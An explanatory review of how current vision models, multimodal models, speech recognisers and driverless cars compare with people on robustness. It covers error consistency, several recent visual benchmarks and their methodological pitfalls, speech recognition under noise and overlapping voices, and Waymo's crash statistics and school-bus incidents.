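Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different images. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) measured this with error consistency, which compares two observers image by image. It is the same calculation as Cohen's kappa (κ), a measure of agreement from the social sciences.

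The first step is to find the share of images on which the observers agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Call this share c_obs. Some agreement will happen by chance. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that is possible:

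κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

If a person and a model each classify 80 of 100 images correctly, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Both accuracies are 80% in every row of this table, but κ depends on how many images they both misclassify.

| Errors on the same images | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
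| 10 | 70 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 1 |

The correction for chance matters most when accuracy is high. As Geirhos and colleagues pointed out in 2021, two observers who are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90% of images, even if they never get the same image wrong.

In the 2020 experiments, people tended to fail on the same images as each other, and convolutional networks were even more consistent with each other in their errors. Error consistency between people and networks was close to zero for line drawings and for images with conflicting shape and texture. The networks' reliance on texture may partly explain this.

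The 2021 study found that more accurate models also made more human-like errors on the five sets of images where people were still more accurate. On sketches, a few models trained on very large datasets agreed with people more than with standard networks. On the other twelve sets, where the best models beat people, the errors of more accurate models were no more human-like.

*LAION-C* does not settle whether newer models have become more human-like. It reports error consistency (κ) between people and models of 0 to 0.4 in the main text and 0.15 to 0.45 in a figure caption, and interprets this as a sign that better performance has not made models more human-like. But every participant saw different images, so nobody can calculate how well people agree with each other. A κ of 0.4 would be low if two people typically reached 0.8, but high if they typically reached 0.45.

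### Comparing errors at the same level of difficulty

The 2021 data do include several people's answers to the same images. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used them to compare errors at similar levels of difficulty. The strength settings of different distortions are not comparable, since a blur setting of 5 and a noise setting of 5 have nothing in common. Xu and colleagues instead measured how much each setting reduced human accuracy:

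Δ = (mean logit under distortion − mean logit without distortion) / s,

where the logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and s is the standard deviation of the logits for undistorted images. If accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, the logit falls from 2.94 to 0.85. With an invented s of 0.5, Δ would be about −4.2.

The scores fell into four groups, from almost undistorted images to images people could only guess at. Xu and colleagues excluded the last group, because errors on unrecognisable images can't be used to learn how an observer sees. Some earlier studies had included such images in their averages.

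They combined error consistency with a second measure, misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. Error consistency treats all wrong answers alike, so two observers count as agreeing if one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a bear. Under moderate distortion, people often chose the same wrong answer, which suggests that the distorted image resembled a particular other object. Under severe distortion, their wrong answers matched less often.

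Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Under severe distortion the order reversed, and the convolutional networks' agreement with people fell close to zero for some distortions. Models trained to match images with text were the most consistently human-like at both levels. No model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other.

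The human baseline is imprecise because there were only four people for each setting. Models of different types also had different training data, so the rankings can't show whether a model's design or its training was responsible for its performance.

### Which categories do they confuse?

In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) reanalysed the 2018 data to examine the direction of mistakes. For example, an observer may often call a distorted cat a dog but seldom call a distorted dog a cat. The 16 categories in the data form 120 pairs.

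Let C_ij be the share of images of category i that an observer assigns to category j. A pair is asymmetric if C_ij and C_ji differ. Two measures describe the overall pattern:

- Breadth is the share of the 120 pairs that are asymmetric.
- Strength is the average difference between C_ij and C_ji among the asymmetric pairs.

If an observer labels 6% of cat images as dogs and 3% of dog images as cats, the pair counts towards breadth and has a difference of 0.03. A pair does not count if the observer never confuses the two categories or confuses them equally often in both directions.

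Breadth was 0.712 for people, or about 85 of the 120 pairs. For the three standard networks from 2018, it was between 0.446 and 0.457, or about 54 pairs. Across all the networks in the 2018 data, including those trained on distortions, breadth averaged 0.535. Strength was lower for people, at 0.042, than for all networks together, at 0.141. People therefore made smaller one-way confusions between more pairs of categories than networks did. The network that called noisy images bottles is an extreme example of the networks' pattern.

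The networks' most common wrong answers also changed with the type of distortion, while people's were more stable. Knowing how a network fails on noisy images would therefore not help much in predicting how it fails on blurred ones.

Some networks trained on distortions had an overall asymmetry score similar to people's, but for a different reason. Their one-way confusions were weaker and still covered fewer pairs, with a breadth of 0.503 to 0.583. These networks also made fewer errors than people, which gave them fewer chances to confuse each pair.

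Breadth is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the number of errors. A single confusion can make a pair asymmetric, so breadth also tends to rise with the number of answers. The human figure combines several people, and individuals had lower breadth, which Caglar and colleagues attribute to each person giving fewer answers. The result for strength is more secure, because every individual had weaker one-way confusions than the standard networks.

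The same contrast appeared in 15 newer models when the different strengths of each distortion were combined. The models ranked most human-like by error consistency had a breadth of 0.495, compared with 0.923 for people on the same data.

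## Which visual tasks that people find easy do current multimodal models fail?

Multimodal models, which are large language models that accept images, still make many mistakes when they count objects, follow a line through crossings or work out how many blocks are in a stack. These tasks test reliability on pictures that nobody has altered to mislead a model. In three studies from 2026, people answered 94% to 96% of the questions correctly, while the best model in each study scored between 11% and 67%. Newer models have improved a great deal on some of these tasks, but much less on counting.

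### Tangled lines and stacked blocks

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) introduced BabyVision, a test with 388 questions of 22 types, where each question is about one picture. The researchers took the types from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, then searched the web for suitable pictures. Two experts independently checked that each question had one clear answer that a person could find mainly by looking.

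Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed a puzzle that asks which object goes into which bin. The picture shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each joined by a winding line to one of three coloured bins. The model switched lines at a crossing and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. Another type of question asks how many cubes are in a stack, including any hidden behind others.

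Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered the full set. The table compares their scores with those of the two best models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on some of the question types. Scores are percentages, and the models' scores are averaged over repeated runs.

| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count stacked blocks | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
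| Connect the lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Lines observation | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 |
| Maze | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Find the same figure | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
| Count matching patterns | 92.7 | 61.4 | 25.7 |
| Logic patterns | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| All 388 questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 |

No model that Chen and colleagues tested got more than 21.2% of the block-counting questions right. The two best models did better on patterns that follow a rule, such as a shape that turns by the same amount at each step. Gemini scored 83.3% on one type of line-following question and 13.2% on the other, so "tracing a line" can't be a single skill that a model has or lacks. But each type has fewer than 18 questions on average, so the scores for individual types are imprecise.

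### How the models compare with children

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school, 20 each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Each group had one 45-minute class period. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above the average 3-year-old and about 20 percentage points below the typical 6-year-old. Most of the other models scored well below the 3-year-olds.

On a 20-question test, 20 percentage points is only four questions. The abstract's claim that even 3-year-olds can solve such tasks "effortlessly" is too strong, because the 3-year-olds scored lower on average than a model that failed many of them. The comparison with adults is more reliable because the adults answered all 388 questions.

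*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with older models, using 500 multiple-choice questions in ten tasks that children of 6 or 7 should manage. The children had to read a clock, find numbers in ascending order in a scrambled grid and follow one of several tangled lines. They also counted body parts in pictures where the number was sometimes wrong, such as a cat with five legs.

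The children averaged 95.3 out of 100, while the best of 20 models, GPT-5, scored 67.3. The difference was largest for visual tracking, where the children scored 95.8 and GPT-5 scored 48.0, and smallest for visual memory, where the children scored 96.4 and GPT-5 scored 82.0. The human scores come from only three children, so they show that some 6-year-olds find the questions easy but are not a norm for that age.

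Wang and colleagues concluded that making a model larger does little for basic vision. In the Qwen3-VL family, the model with 8 billion weights scored 38.6 and the one with 30 billion scored 36.3. BabyVision tested a wider range of sizes in the same family and found that size helped somewhat. Accuracy rose from 13.1% with 8 billion weights to 22.2% with 235 billion, but the larger model was still 72 points behind adults.

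### Pictures that need more than one look

The lowest scores come from ActiveVision, a test designed so that nobody could solve its tasks from a single glance or a short description (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers*). In one task, the viewer counts the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. In another, they follow a rope from a marked end through all its crossings and list the labels along the way. In others, they count the pieces of cloth that have the same outline as a template, or find the parts that differ between two similar panels.

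Each picture starts as a computer-generated drawing whose exact geometry is known, so the right answer is known too. An image generator then repaints it as a realistic scene. For example, a chain of arrows becomes a row of stones linked by footprints, and tangled loops become ropes on driftwood. The test has 17 tasks with five pictures each, or 85 questions.

GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, with 9 right answers out of 85, or 10.6%. It got none right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave three right answers. Three people scored 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%, an average of 96.1%, and took about 34 seconds per question. Their high scores suggest that the repainting seldom spoiled the answers.

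One wrong label in a long list makes the whole answer wrong. This scoring might have hidden some partial success, so Zhang and colleagues examined the errors. On three tasks that ask for an ordered list, most answers went wrong within the first one or two steps, and no list was entirely right. When counting, models missed a larger share of the objects as the number of objects rose. On the tasks that compare two panels, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference at its three highest reasoning settings, usually by answering that there was none.

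More reasoning made little difference. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5's correct answers rose from two to nine, while the cost per answer rose almost a hundredfold. GPT-5.5 also got two right when Zhang and colleagues sent the questions without the pictures.

### What changes when models can write code

A model may be able to solve a visual task without seeing the picture well if it can write a program that measures the picture. Zhang and colleagues gave three models a computer to write and run code on. This table gives the percentage of the 85 questions that each model answered correctly.

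| Model | Without tools | With code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6 | 37.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4 | 24.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 | 50.6 |

Code helped most with comparing shapes, where a program can cut out the template and measure it against each candidate. It helped less with tracing, and no model solved any of the five pictures of tangled loops. The models took 12 to 15 minutes per question, about 25 times as long as people.

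Many of the remaining errors came from programs that misclassified realistic textures. In one picture of a hedge maze, a program labeled a shaded piece of hedge as a path and found a route through it. The model checked the resulting picture and accepted the route. A person would have seen the mistake at a glance, so a model that uses code still needs enough visual skill to check the result.

These tests predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, so the 10.6% figure does not show what the newest models can do.

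### The rise in BabyVision scores

BabyVision scores rose quickly after January 2026. A website that collects benchmark results lists 82.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and 76.3% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The developers appear to have reported both scores themselves, and no independent group seems to have confirmed them. If the higher score is comparable with the original results, the gap between the best model and adults shrank from 44 points to 12 within a year.

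This score may not be comparable with those in the original study. Alibaba Cloud reported an earlier Qwen model's BabyVision score with a code interpreter, which lets the model run programs on the picture. The original study used no such tool. On ActiveVision, code alone raised GPT-5.5's score by 27 points, so it could account for a large part of a rise like this one. Tabbit's *Qwen3.8-Max*, a page about Alibaba's release notes, also warns that the test set-up, samples and reasoning settings vary between benchmarks. Alibaba updated the model in September, but according to DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max-0902 for coding, agents and vision*, it published no new vision scores for that version.

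Practice on similar questions can also raise a score. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 more questions in the style of BabyVision and trained a small Qwen model on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. Its overall BabyVision accuracy rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its accuracy on the tracking questions fell slightly, from 10.8% to 9.6%. A higher overall score therefore does not necessarily mean that every skill has improved. The questions have been public since January, so developers can easily train on material like them.

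### Nearly three thousand questions that people had solved

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) is a larger and more recent test that includes some of the newest models. It has 2,876 questions with short answers. Most of the researchers worked at ByteDance, which develops its own multimodal models.

They chose the questions as follows:

1. One group of annotators wrote a question and an answer for each picture.
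2. Three other adults answered it independently, with a limit of 60 seconds. They could zoom in but could not edit the picture.
3. A question passed if all three gave the right answer and none of them found it ambiguous.
4. If they disagreed, the researchers revised the question and had it reviewed again, or dropped it. When they put the disagreement down to one person's slip, they could keep the question after an additional independent review.
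5. They removed questions that could be answered without the picture.
6. They ran models on the remaining questions and removed those that the models had mastered.

Three people therefore solved almost every question without error, though the fourth step allows exceptions. Eight models then had three tries at each question. For three of those models, the table shows the percentage of questions each answered correctly at least once. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, Qwen3.8 Max came second, and Qwen3-VL-235B is an older model that was also tested on BabyVision.

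| Ability | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8 Max | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 27.5 | 22.9 | 8.4 |
| Reading the content of text | 137 | 45.3 | 42.3 | 27.7 |
| Recognising contours | 61 | 68.9 | 54.1 | 24.6 |
| Tracing lines | 25 | 84.0 | 80.0 | 32.0 |
| Reading charts | 475 | 78.7 | 67.4 | 27.2 |
| Recognising shapes | 247 | 89.9 | 84.2 | 38.1 |
| All questions | 2,876 | 65.6 | 63.9 | 32.4 |

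No model scored above 27.5% on counting. Counting makes up less than 5% of the questions, while reading text and interpreting charts and shapes make up 71%, so the overall score barely reflects how well a model counts.

One counting question shows many coloured rings and asks how many match the colour of a marked one. The right answer is 106. Four leading models gave totals between 16 and 171, and the same model often gave a different total on each try. Su and colleagues removed questions that needed extensive manual counting, but a person would have to count almost two rings per second to reach 106 in a minute. Some counting questions may therefore be harder for people than the selection rules suggest.

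All four models failed on a drawing of a fox that faces the viewer but looks to the left. In all three tries, each model answered that the fox was looking at the viewer. All four also misread the letters "cirto" in a comic-style speech bubble as "grito", the Spanish word for a shout, every time.

### One right answer in three tries

The scores in this table use a measure called pass@3, which counts a question as solved if at least one of three tries is right. Suppose that s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the results of the three tries at a question, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The question then scores

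max(s₁, s₂, s₃),

and pass@3 is the average of these scores over all questions. Ordinary accuracy would instead use (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3 for each question. On a question that the model never gets right, both are zero. On one that it gets right at least once, pass@3 gives 1, while ordinary accuracy gives one third, two thirds or 1. It follows that

pass@3 / 3 ≤ average accuracy on a single try ≤ pass@3.

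GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 is 65.6%, so its average accuracy could be anywhere from 21.9%, if it got each solved question right only once in three attempts, to 65.6%, if it got them right every time. For counting, the range is 9.2% to 27.5%.

The lowest values are unlikely. If every question were equally hard and the three tries were independent, the chance p of a right answer on one try would satisfy

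1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.656,

which gives p = 30%. Real questions differ in difficulty, and for the same pass@3 that makes the average chance higher. A model with an average of 30% would still be wrong on most single tries, so the published score can't tell a user how often to trust an answer.

Guessing is also more likely to succeed when a program gets several tries. The fox question lists five directions, so a program that picks one at random each time has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of being right at least once in three tries. Most of the questions don't list options, so guessing helps less with those.

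The comparison favors the models, because people normally had to be right three times out of three for a question to enter the test, while a model has to be right only once. But those people's success can't also serve as a human score, because it was used to select the questions. Su and colleagues report no human score, and a new group of people would probably get some of the questions wrong.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

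The overall score is hard to interpret because, in the last selection step, Su and colleagues removed questions that models had mastered, to keep the test difficult. The score therefore measures performance only on the questions that remained. Removing the others did not make the remaining questions less fair, because Su and colleagues had already checked that people could solve them.

The effect can be very large. Suppose that a model solves a share a of all the candidate questions, and that the selection removes a share r of the ones it solves and none of the ones it fails. Its score on the remaining questions is then

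a(1 − r) / ( a(1 − r) + 1 − a ).

In one invented case, a model solves 950 of 1,000 candidate questions and fails 50. If the selection removes 90% of the solved questions, 95 solved and 50 failed questions remain, and the model's score is 95 ÷ 145, or 65.5%. The table adds two more invented cases with nearly the same score.

| Share of candidates the model solves | Share of those removed | Score on the rest |
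|---|---|---|
| 65.6% | 0% | 65.6% |
| 80% | 52% | 65.8% |
| 95% | 90% | 65.5% |

A model that fails a third of such questions and one that fails a twentieth could therefore get the same published score. Su and colleagues do not say how many questions they removed, which models they used or what counted as mastery, so nobody can calculate the original failure rate. They acknowledge that the scores do not estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

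Counting scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. *Muse Spark 1.1 vs Muse Spark 1.3*, a comparison by Roboflow, which sells computer vision tools, reports that the two Meta models scored 76.6% and 74.3% on Roboflow's own counting test. The models and pictures differ from those behind the 27.5% counting score, but that lower score clearly does not mean that models get three out of four everyday counts wrong.

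The selection can also distort the ranking. It removes the questions that the models used for selection could solve, but a new model loses only the ones that those models could solve too. The new model then scores higher, even if it is no better than the others. Without knowing which models Su and colleagues used, readers can't tell how much of GPT-6 Astra's lead comes from this.

The failures exist regardless of the selection. GPT-6 Astra failed about 990 questions three times in a row, 95 of them about counting, and people had solved nearly all of these within a minute. Some of the failures may be marking errors, since another language model judged the answers and the paper reports no human check of its decisions.

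### Can models be improving quickly and still fail easy questions?

The rise on BabyVision is compatible with the low scores on HumanSightBench. BabyVision keeps the same questions, so its scores can track progress over time. HumanSightBench removes questions that models already solve, and such a test will show large failures whenever researchers build it, as long as they can find questions that people can solve and models can't.

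All eight models answered the same HumanSightBench questions, so their scores provide some evidence of progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6% overall, up from 37.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores rose from 28% to 84% on line tracing and from 10.7% to 27.5% on counting. Qwen3.8 Max scored about twice as high as the older Qwen3-VL-235B, which makes a large gain on BabyVision more believable, although Alibaba's figure is unconfirmed. Part of these differences could come from how the questions were selected, if the older models were used in the selection.

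Line tracing was one of the clearest failures in January 2026, but the newest models seem to have overcome much of the problem in simple pictures with short lines. The evidence is limited because HumanSightBench has only 25 line-tracing questions and counts an answer as correct if a model succeeds in at least one of three tries. Long ropes with many crossings, like those in ActiveVision, are a much harder test, and there seem to be no published results for GPT-6 Astra on them.

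Models have also improved at counting, but from a lower level. In an earlier round of HumanSightBench tests, none of the eight models answered correctly in any of three tries on 62% of the counting questions, compared with 16% of questions overall. Because models from so many developers share this weakness, it is unlikely to come from one company's training data or design.

### Do models lose detail when they turn pictures into words?

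Chen and colleagues attribute most of the BabyVision failures to what they call the verbalization bottleneck. In their account, a multimodal model translates a picture into a language-like form before reasoning about it. Words can describe "a red car on a road" without much loss, but not the exact curve of an edge or the position of a crossing.

In one example, the task is to choose the piece that fits a gap in a pattern of hexagons. A person compares the outlines directly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview instead described the pieces in words, noting a "shoulder" on one and a narrow "neck" on another, and chose the wrong one. A model that relies on verbal descriptions has the same difficulty with the line questions. "It curves down and to the left" may be true of several lines at a crossing, so the model can easily follow the wrong one.

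Two BabyVision results fit this explanation. Models did best on patterns that follow a rule words can express. Training that encouraged a small model to reason at greater length improved its results on most types of question but not on tracking, which is probably the hardest to put into words.

Other results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Chen and colleagues also tested three image generators, which can draw an answer on the picture instead of stating it. The best got 18.3% of 280 questions right, and all three scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines. If words were the only obstacle, drawing should have helped. However, the generators were different systems from the models in the main test and may have been worse at understanding the questions.

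Zhang and colleagues point out that a multimodal model stores the picture as a series of numerical codes, which it can in principle consult again at every step of its reasoning instead of working from a description. They suspect that current models do this badly. A person counting patches of grassland keeps looking back to see which ones are left, whereas the models' answers resemble estimates from a single look. This would explain why GPT-5.5 gained so little from longer reasoning, but it too is an inference from behaviour. Neither group tested it directly by changing only how a model uses a picture.

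Some failures involve details that are easy to put into words. Four models replaced the letters "cirto" with a real word, and Wang and colleagues found that models counted four legs on a five-legged cat. In both cases the models gave the answer that would be usual for similar pictures. The limits of verbal description also can't explain why ordinary image classifiers misread altered digits, because those networks produce a label without describing the image.

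## Does the gap appear in speech recognition and driving?

Speech recognisers can match or beat people at transcribing a single voice in noise, but they do much worse when several people talk at once. Driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, yet some have driven past stopped school buses or into floodwater. The speech results mostly concern recognition itself, while crash rates depend on the whole vehicle, not just its perception.

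### Counting wrong words

Researchers usually score a speech recogniser by its word error rate (WER), which compares its transcript with a correct one:

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words it replaced with other words, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the speaker said. Suppose someone says "turn left at the second light" and the transcript reads "turn left at second flight now". One word is missing, one is wrong and one is extra, so the WER is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. The rate can exceed 100%, because a transcript can contain any number of extra words.

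In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), 20 people transcribed recordings made from mixtures of speech and noise at −2.5 to 10 decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale for the power of the speech relative to the noise. At 10 dB the speech is ten times as powerful as the noise, and at −2.5 dB it is about half as powerful. The listeners could pause, replay a passage and mark words as incomprehensible. Replaying probably lowers the human error rate, so the rules of a listening test matter, as viewing time does in a vision test.

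### One voice in noise

Speech recognisers do best with a single speaker. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* summarises two earlier comparisons that included OpenAI's Whisper. In one, Whisper-large-v3 outperformed native listeners in most kinds of noise but only matched them in realistic pub noise. The other used second-language English in steady noise with the same mix of frequencies as speech, and is the closest of these tests to an unfamiliar accent. Of the four recognisers in that comparison, only Whisper-large matched or beat the listeners, and only when the noise was fairly weak.

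People had a clearer advantage when a radio signal was damaged. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested speech passed through two codecs, which compress sound for transmission, with bit errors added in bursts of different lengths. People were significantly more accurate than Google's recogniser in every condition, and than the Whisper models in all but three comparisons, all with the shortest bursts. In those three, Whisper Large did slightly worse than people on one codec, and Whisper Medium and Whisper Large did slightly better on the other, but the differences could easily be chance (p between 0.27 and 0.35).

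### Several voices at once

People can follow one speaker among many, an ability psychologists call the cocktail party effect. *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks* (2025) contrasts this ability with evidence that machines match or exceed people on controlled recordings of a single speaker.

*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) found a very large gap between human listeners and a leading speech recogniser. Nine volunteers listened to clips in which voices came from different positions, and on average 92% could repeat the target speaker's sentence. The recogniser's transcripts of overlapping speech were largely unintelligible and often mixed words from both speakers. In heavy noise, its error rate was above 80%. The recogniser was significantly more accurate on overlapping speech when another program separated the voices first, so much of the difficulty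 lay in isolating the voice.

Nine volunteers are too few for a precise human score, and the researchers took some human results from earlier studies. They also describe human performance as near-perfect but give a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 64% in their account of the human test. The evidence for the failure on overlapping speech is more convincing than the evidence for the size of the overall gap.

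### Whispered and impaired speech

Some recognisers also leave out words when a person whispers. In tests for *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), every dictation system had a word error rate between 0.8% and 2.5% on normal speech. On whispered speech, four systems left out 26% to 32% of the words. The others left out at most 3%, so the words were recoverable from the recordings.

One of the four was a Qwen model, which the researchers ran behind a separate speech detector that decides which parts of the audio contain speech. Relaxing the detector's settings cut the share of missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%, so most of the loss had happened before the audio reached the recogniser. The researchers could not make the same check inside the commercial services.

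People have trouble with unfamiliar speech too. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026), listeners heard recordings of one to three words from a Czech speaker with severely impaired speech. The researchers measured character error rate, which is like WER but counts letters instead of words. Untrained listeners averaged 118%, meaning they understood almost nothing. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, and the best of them scored 42%, significantly better than a recogniser tuned to this speaker. That assistant already knew what the speaker was likely to say and had practice with audio alone. A human baseline for unusual speech therefore depends heavily on whether the listener knows the speaker.

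### Text that nobody spoke

Whisper sometimes adds text during silence or after a recording ends. According to *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025), two runs with the same settings can produce different made-up text. A careful human transcriber would not write sentences for a silent passage, although the study tested only machines.

In the study's main trial, Whisper had a WER of 9.5%, of which extra words accounted for 1.3 percentage points. It added nothing after the end of the audio. Invented text was therefore at most a small part of its errors. Such text can still do more harm than its share of the WER suggests, because readers are less likely to notice a fluent invented sentence than a garbled word.

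### How often driverless cars crash

A driverless car's perception software uses cameras and other sensors to work out what is nearby, where it is and what state it is in, such as whether a light is red. Other software predicts how road users will move and chooses what the car should do. A crash rate depends on all these parts, because cautious driving can prevent a crash after a perception error, and a car that detects everything correctly can still make a dangerous move.

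The most detailed figures are for Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police. They had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million miles. This implies a rate of about 4 per million miles for the human drivers, who covered about 222 billion miles.

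Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more recent driving:

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer police-reportable crashes | 90% fewer injury crashes |
| Austin | 4% more police-reportable crashes | 84% fewer injury crashes |

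The two analyses agree closely on injury crashes overall. Their city results cover different kinds of crash, and IIHS had relatively little data for Austin. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, at 0.01 per million miles compared with 0.21 for human drivers.

Neither analysis is fully independent of the company, because Waymo files the crash reports and volunteers the mileage. IIHS researchers also had to judge from written reports which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They counted any crash in which an airbag opened, for example, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left. People fail to report about half of all crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes, but it does not adjust the rate for serious injuries.

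Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 Waymo expected from human drivers over the same distance. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169.

These figures are strong evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate, but much weaker evidence that they perceive hazards as well as people do, because the human average includes drivers who are drunk, drowsy or distracted. Human-level robustness would require a machine to recognise the hazards that an attentive driver sees.

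### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arms are out, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began investigating a Waymo car that had passed a bus with its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted about two dozen such incidents by late January 2026. None involved a collision.

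Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars and explained the defect in a mandatory filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars stopped, or began to stop, for a bus and then set off again too early. The software has a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update in August 2025 changed how it predicted the behaviour of other road users, and afterwards it sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way and moved the car on.

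By this account, the cars had detected the bus, and the fault was in prediction and decision-making. But the account comes from the manufacturer, and the form's field for the cause is blank. The account also links only 12 citations to the defect, all from before Waymo finished installing the fix in mid-November 2025.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later case involving a problem closer to perception. On the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, a person in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

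The software had detected a possible school bus but relied on a person to decide whether its signals were active, and that person got it wrong. Five other passenger vehicles passed the bus, one of them after following the Waymo car. The NTSB did not give a probable cause in its preliminary account.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix was adequate, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, and NHTSA has not yet determined why. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Official documents do not show that a failure to see the buses caused the original defect.

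### Seeing a hazard and acting on it

Other failures show the same need to separate perception from decisions, because a car can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a nearby waterway. Waymo told regulators that the car had detected the floodwater and continued at reduced speed, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1544* (2026). The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), says that on faster roads, a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down without stopping.

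Perception is more likely to be part of the reason for collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. NHTSA wrote to Waymo that several of these involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in May 2025 to improve how they detect and avoid such barriers, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). Because the update changed both detection and avoidance, it does not show how many of the collisions began with a failure to detect the object.

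### How an average can hide a rare failure

Suppose a person and a machine each meet a million driving situations, 1,000 of them unusual. The error rates in this example are invented.

| Situations | Number | Person's errors | Machine's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,000 | 100 (1 in 10,000) | 20 (1 in 50,000) |
| Unusual | 1,000 | 10 (1 in 100) | 40 (4 in 100) |
| All | 1,000,000 | 110 | 60 |

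The machine makes 45% fewer errors overall, but four times as many in unusual situations. If r is the share of unusual situations, the average error rate is

(1 − r) · e_ordinary + r · e_unusual,

where the two values of e are the error rates in each kind of situation. With r at 0.1%, the machine's advantage in ordinary driving outweighs its weakness. If r rose to 0.3%, the person would make about 130 errors and the machine about 140, although neither had become any worse at either kind of situation.

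A weakness of this sort may not show up in crash statistics at all. None of the school bus violations behind Waymo's recall caused a collision, so they didn't raise its crash rate. They also had a common source, since all 3,067 cars ran the affected software. A software update can give thousands of cars the same new fault overnight, which can't happen with human drivers.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, but the company declined. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes a separate statement about one of the violations, in which Waymo pointed out to an Austin television station that its cars had far fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. That is a good reason to think the cars protect pedestrians on average, but it doesn't show how they behave around a stopped bus.

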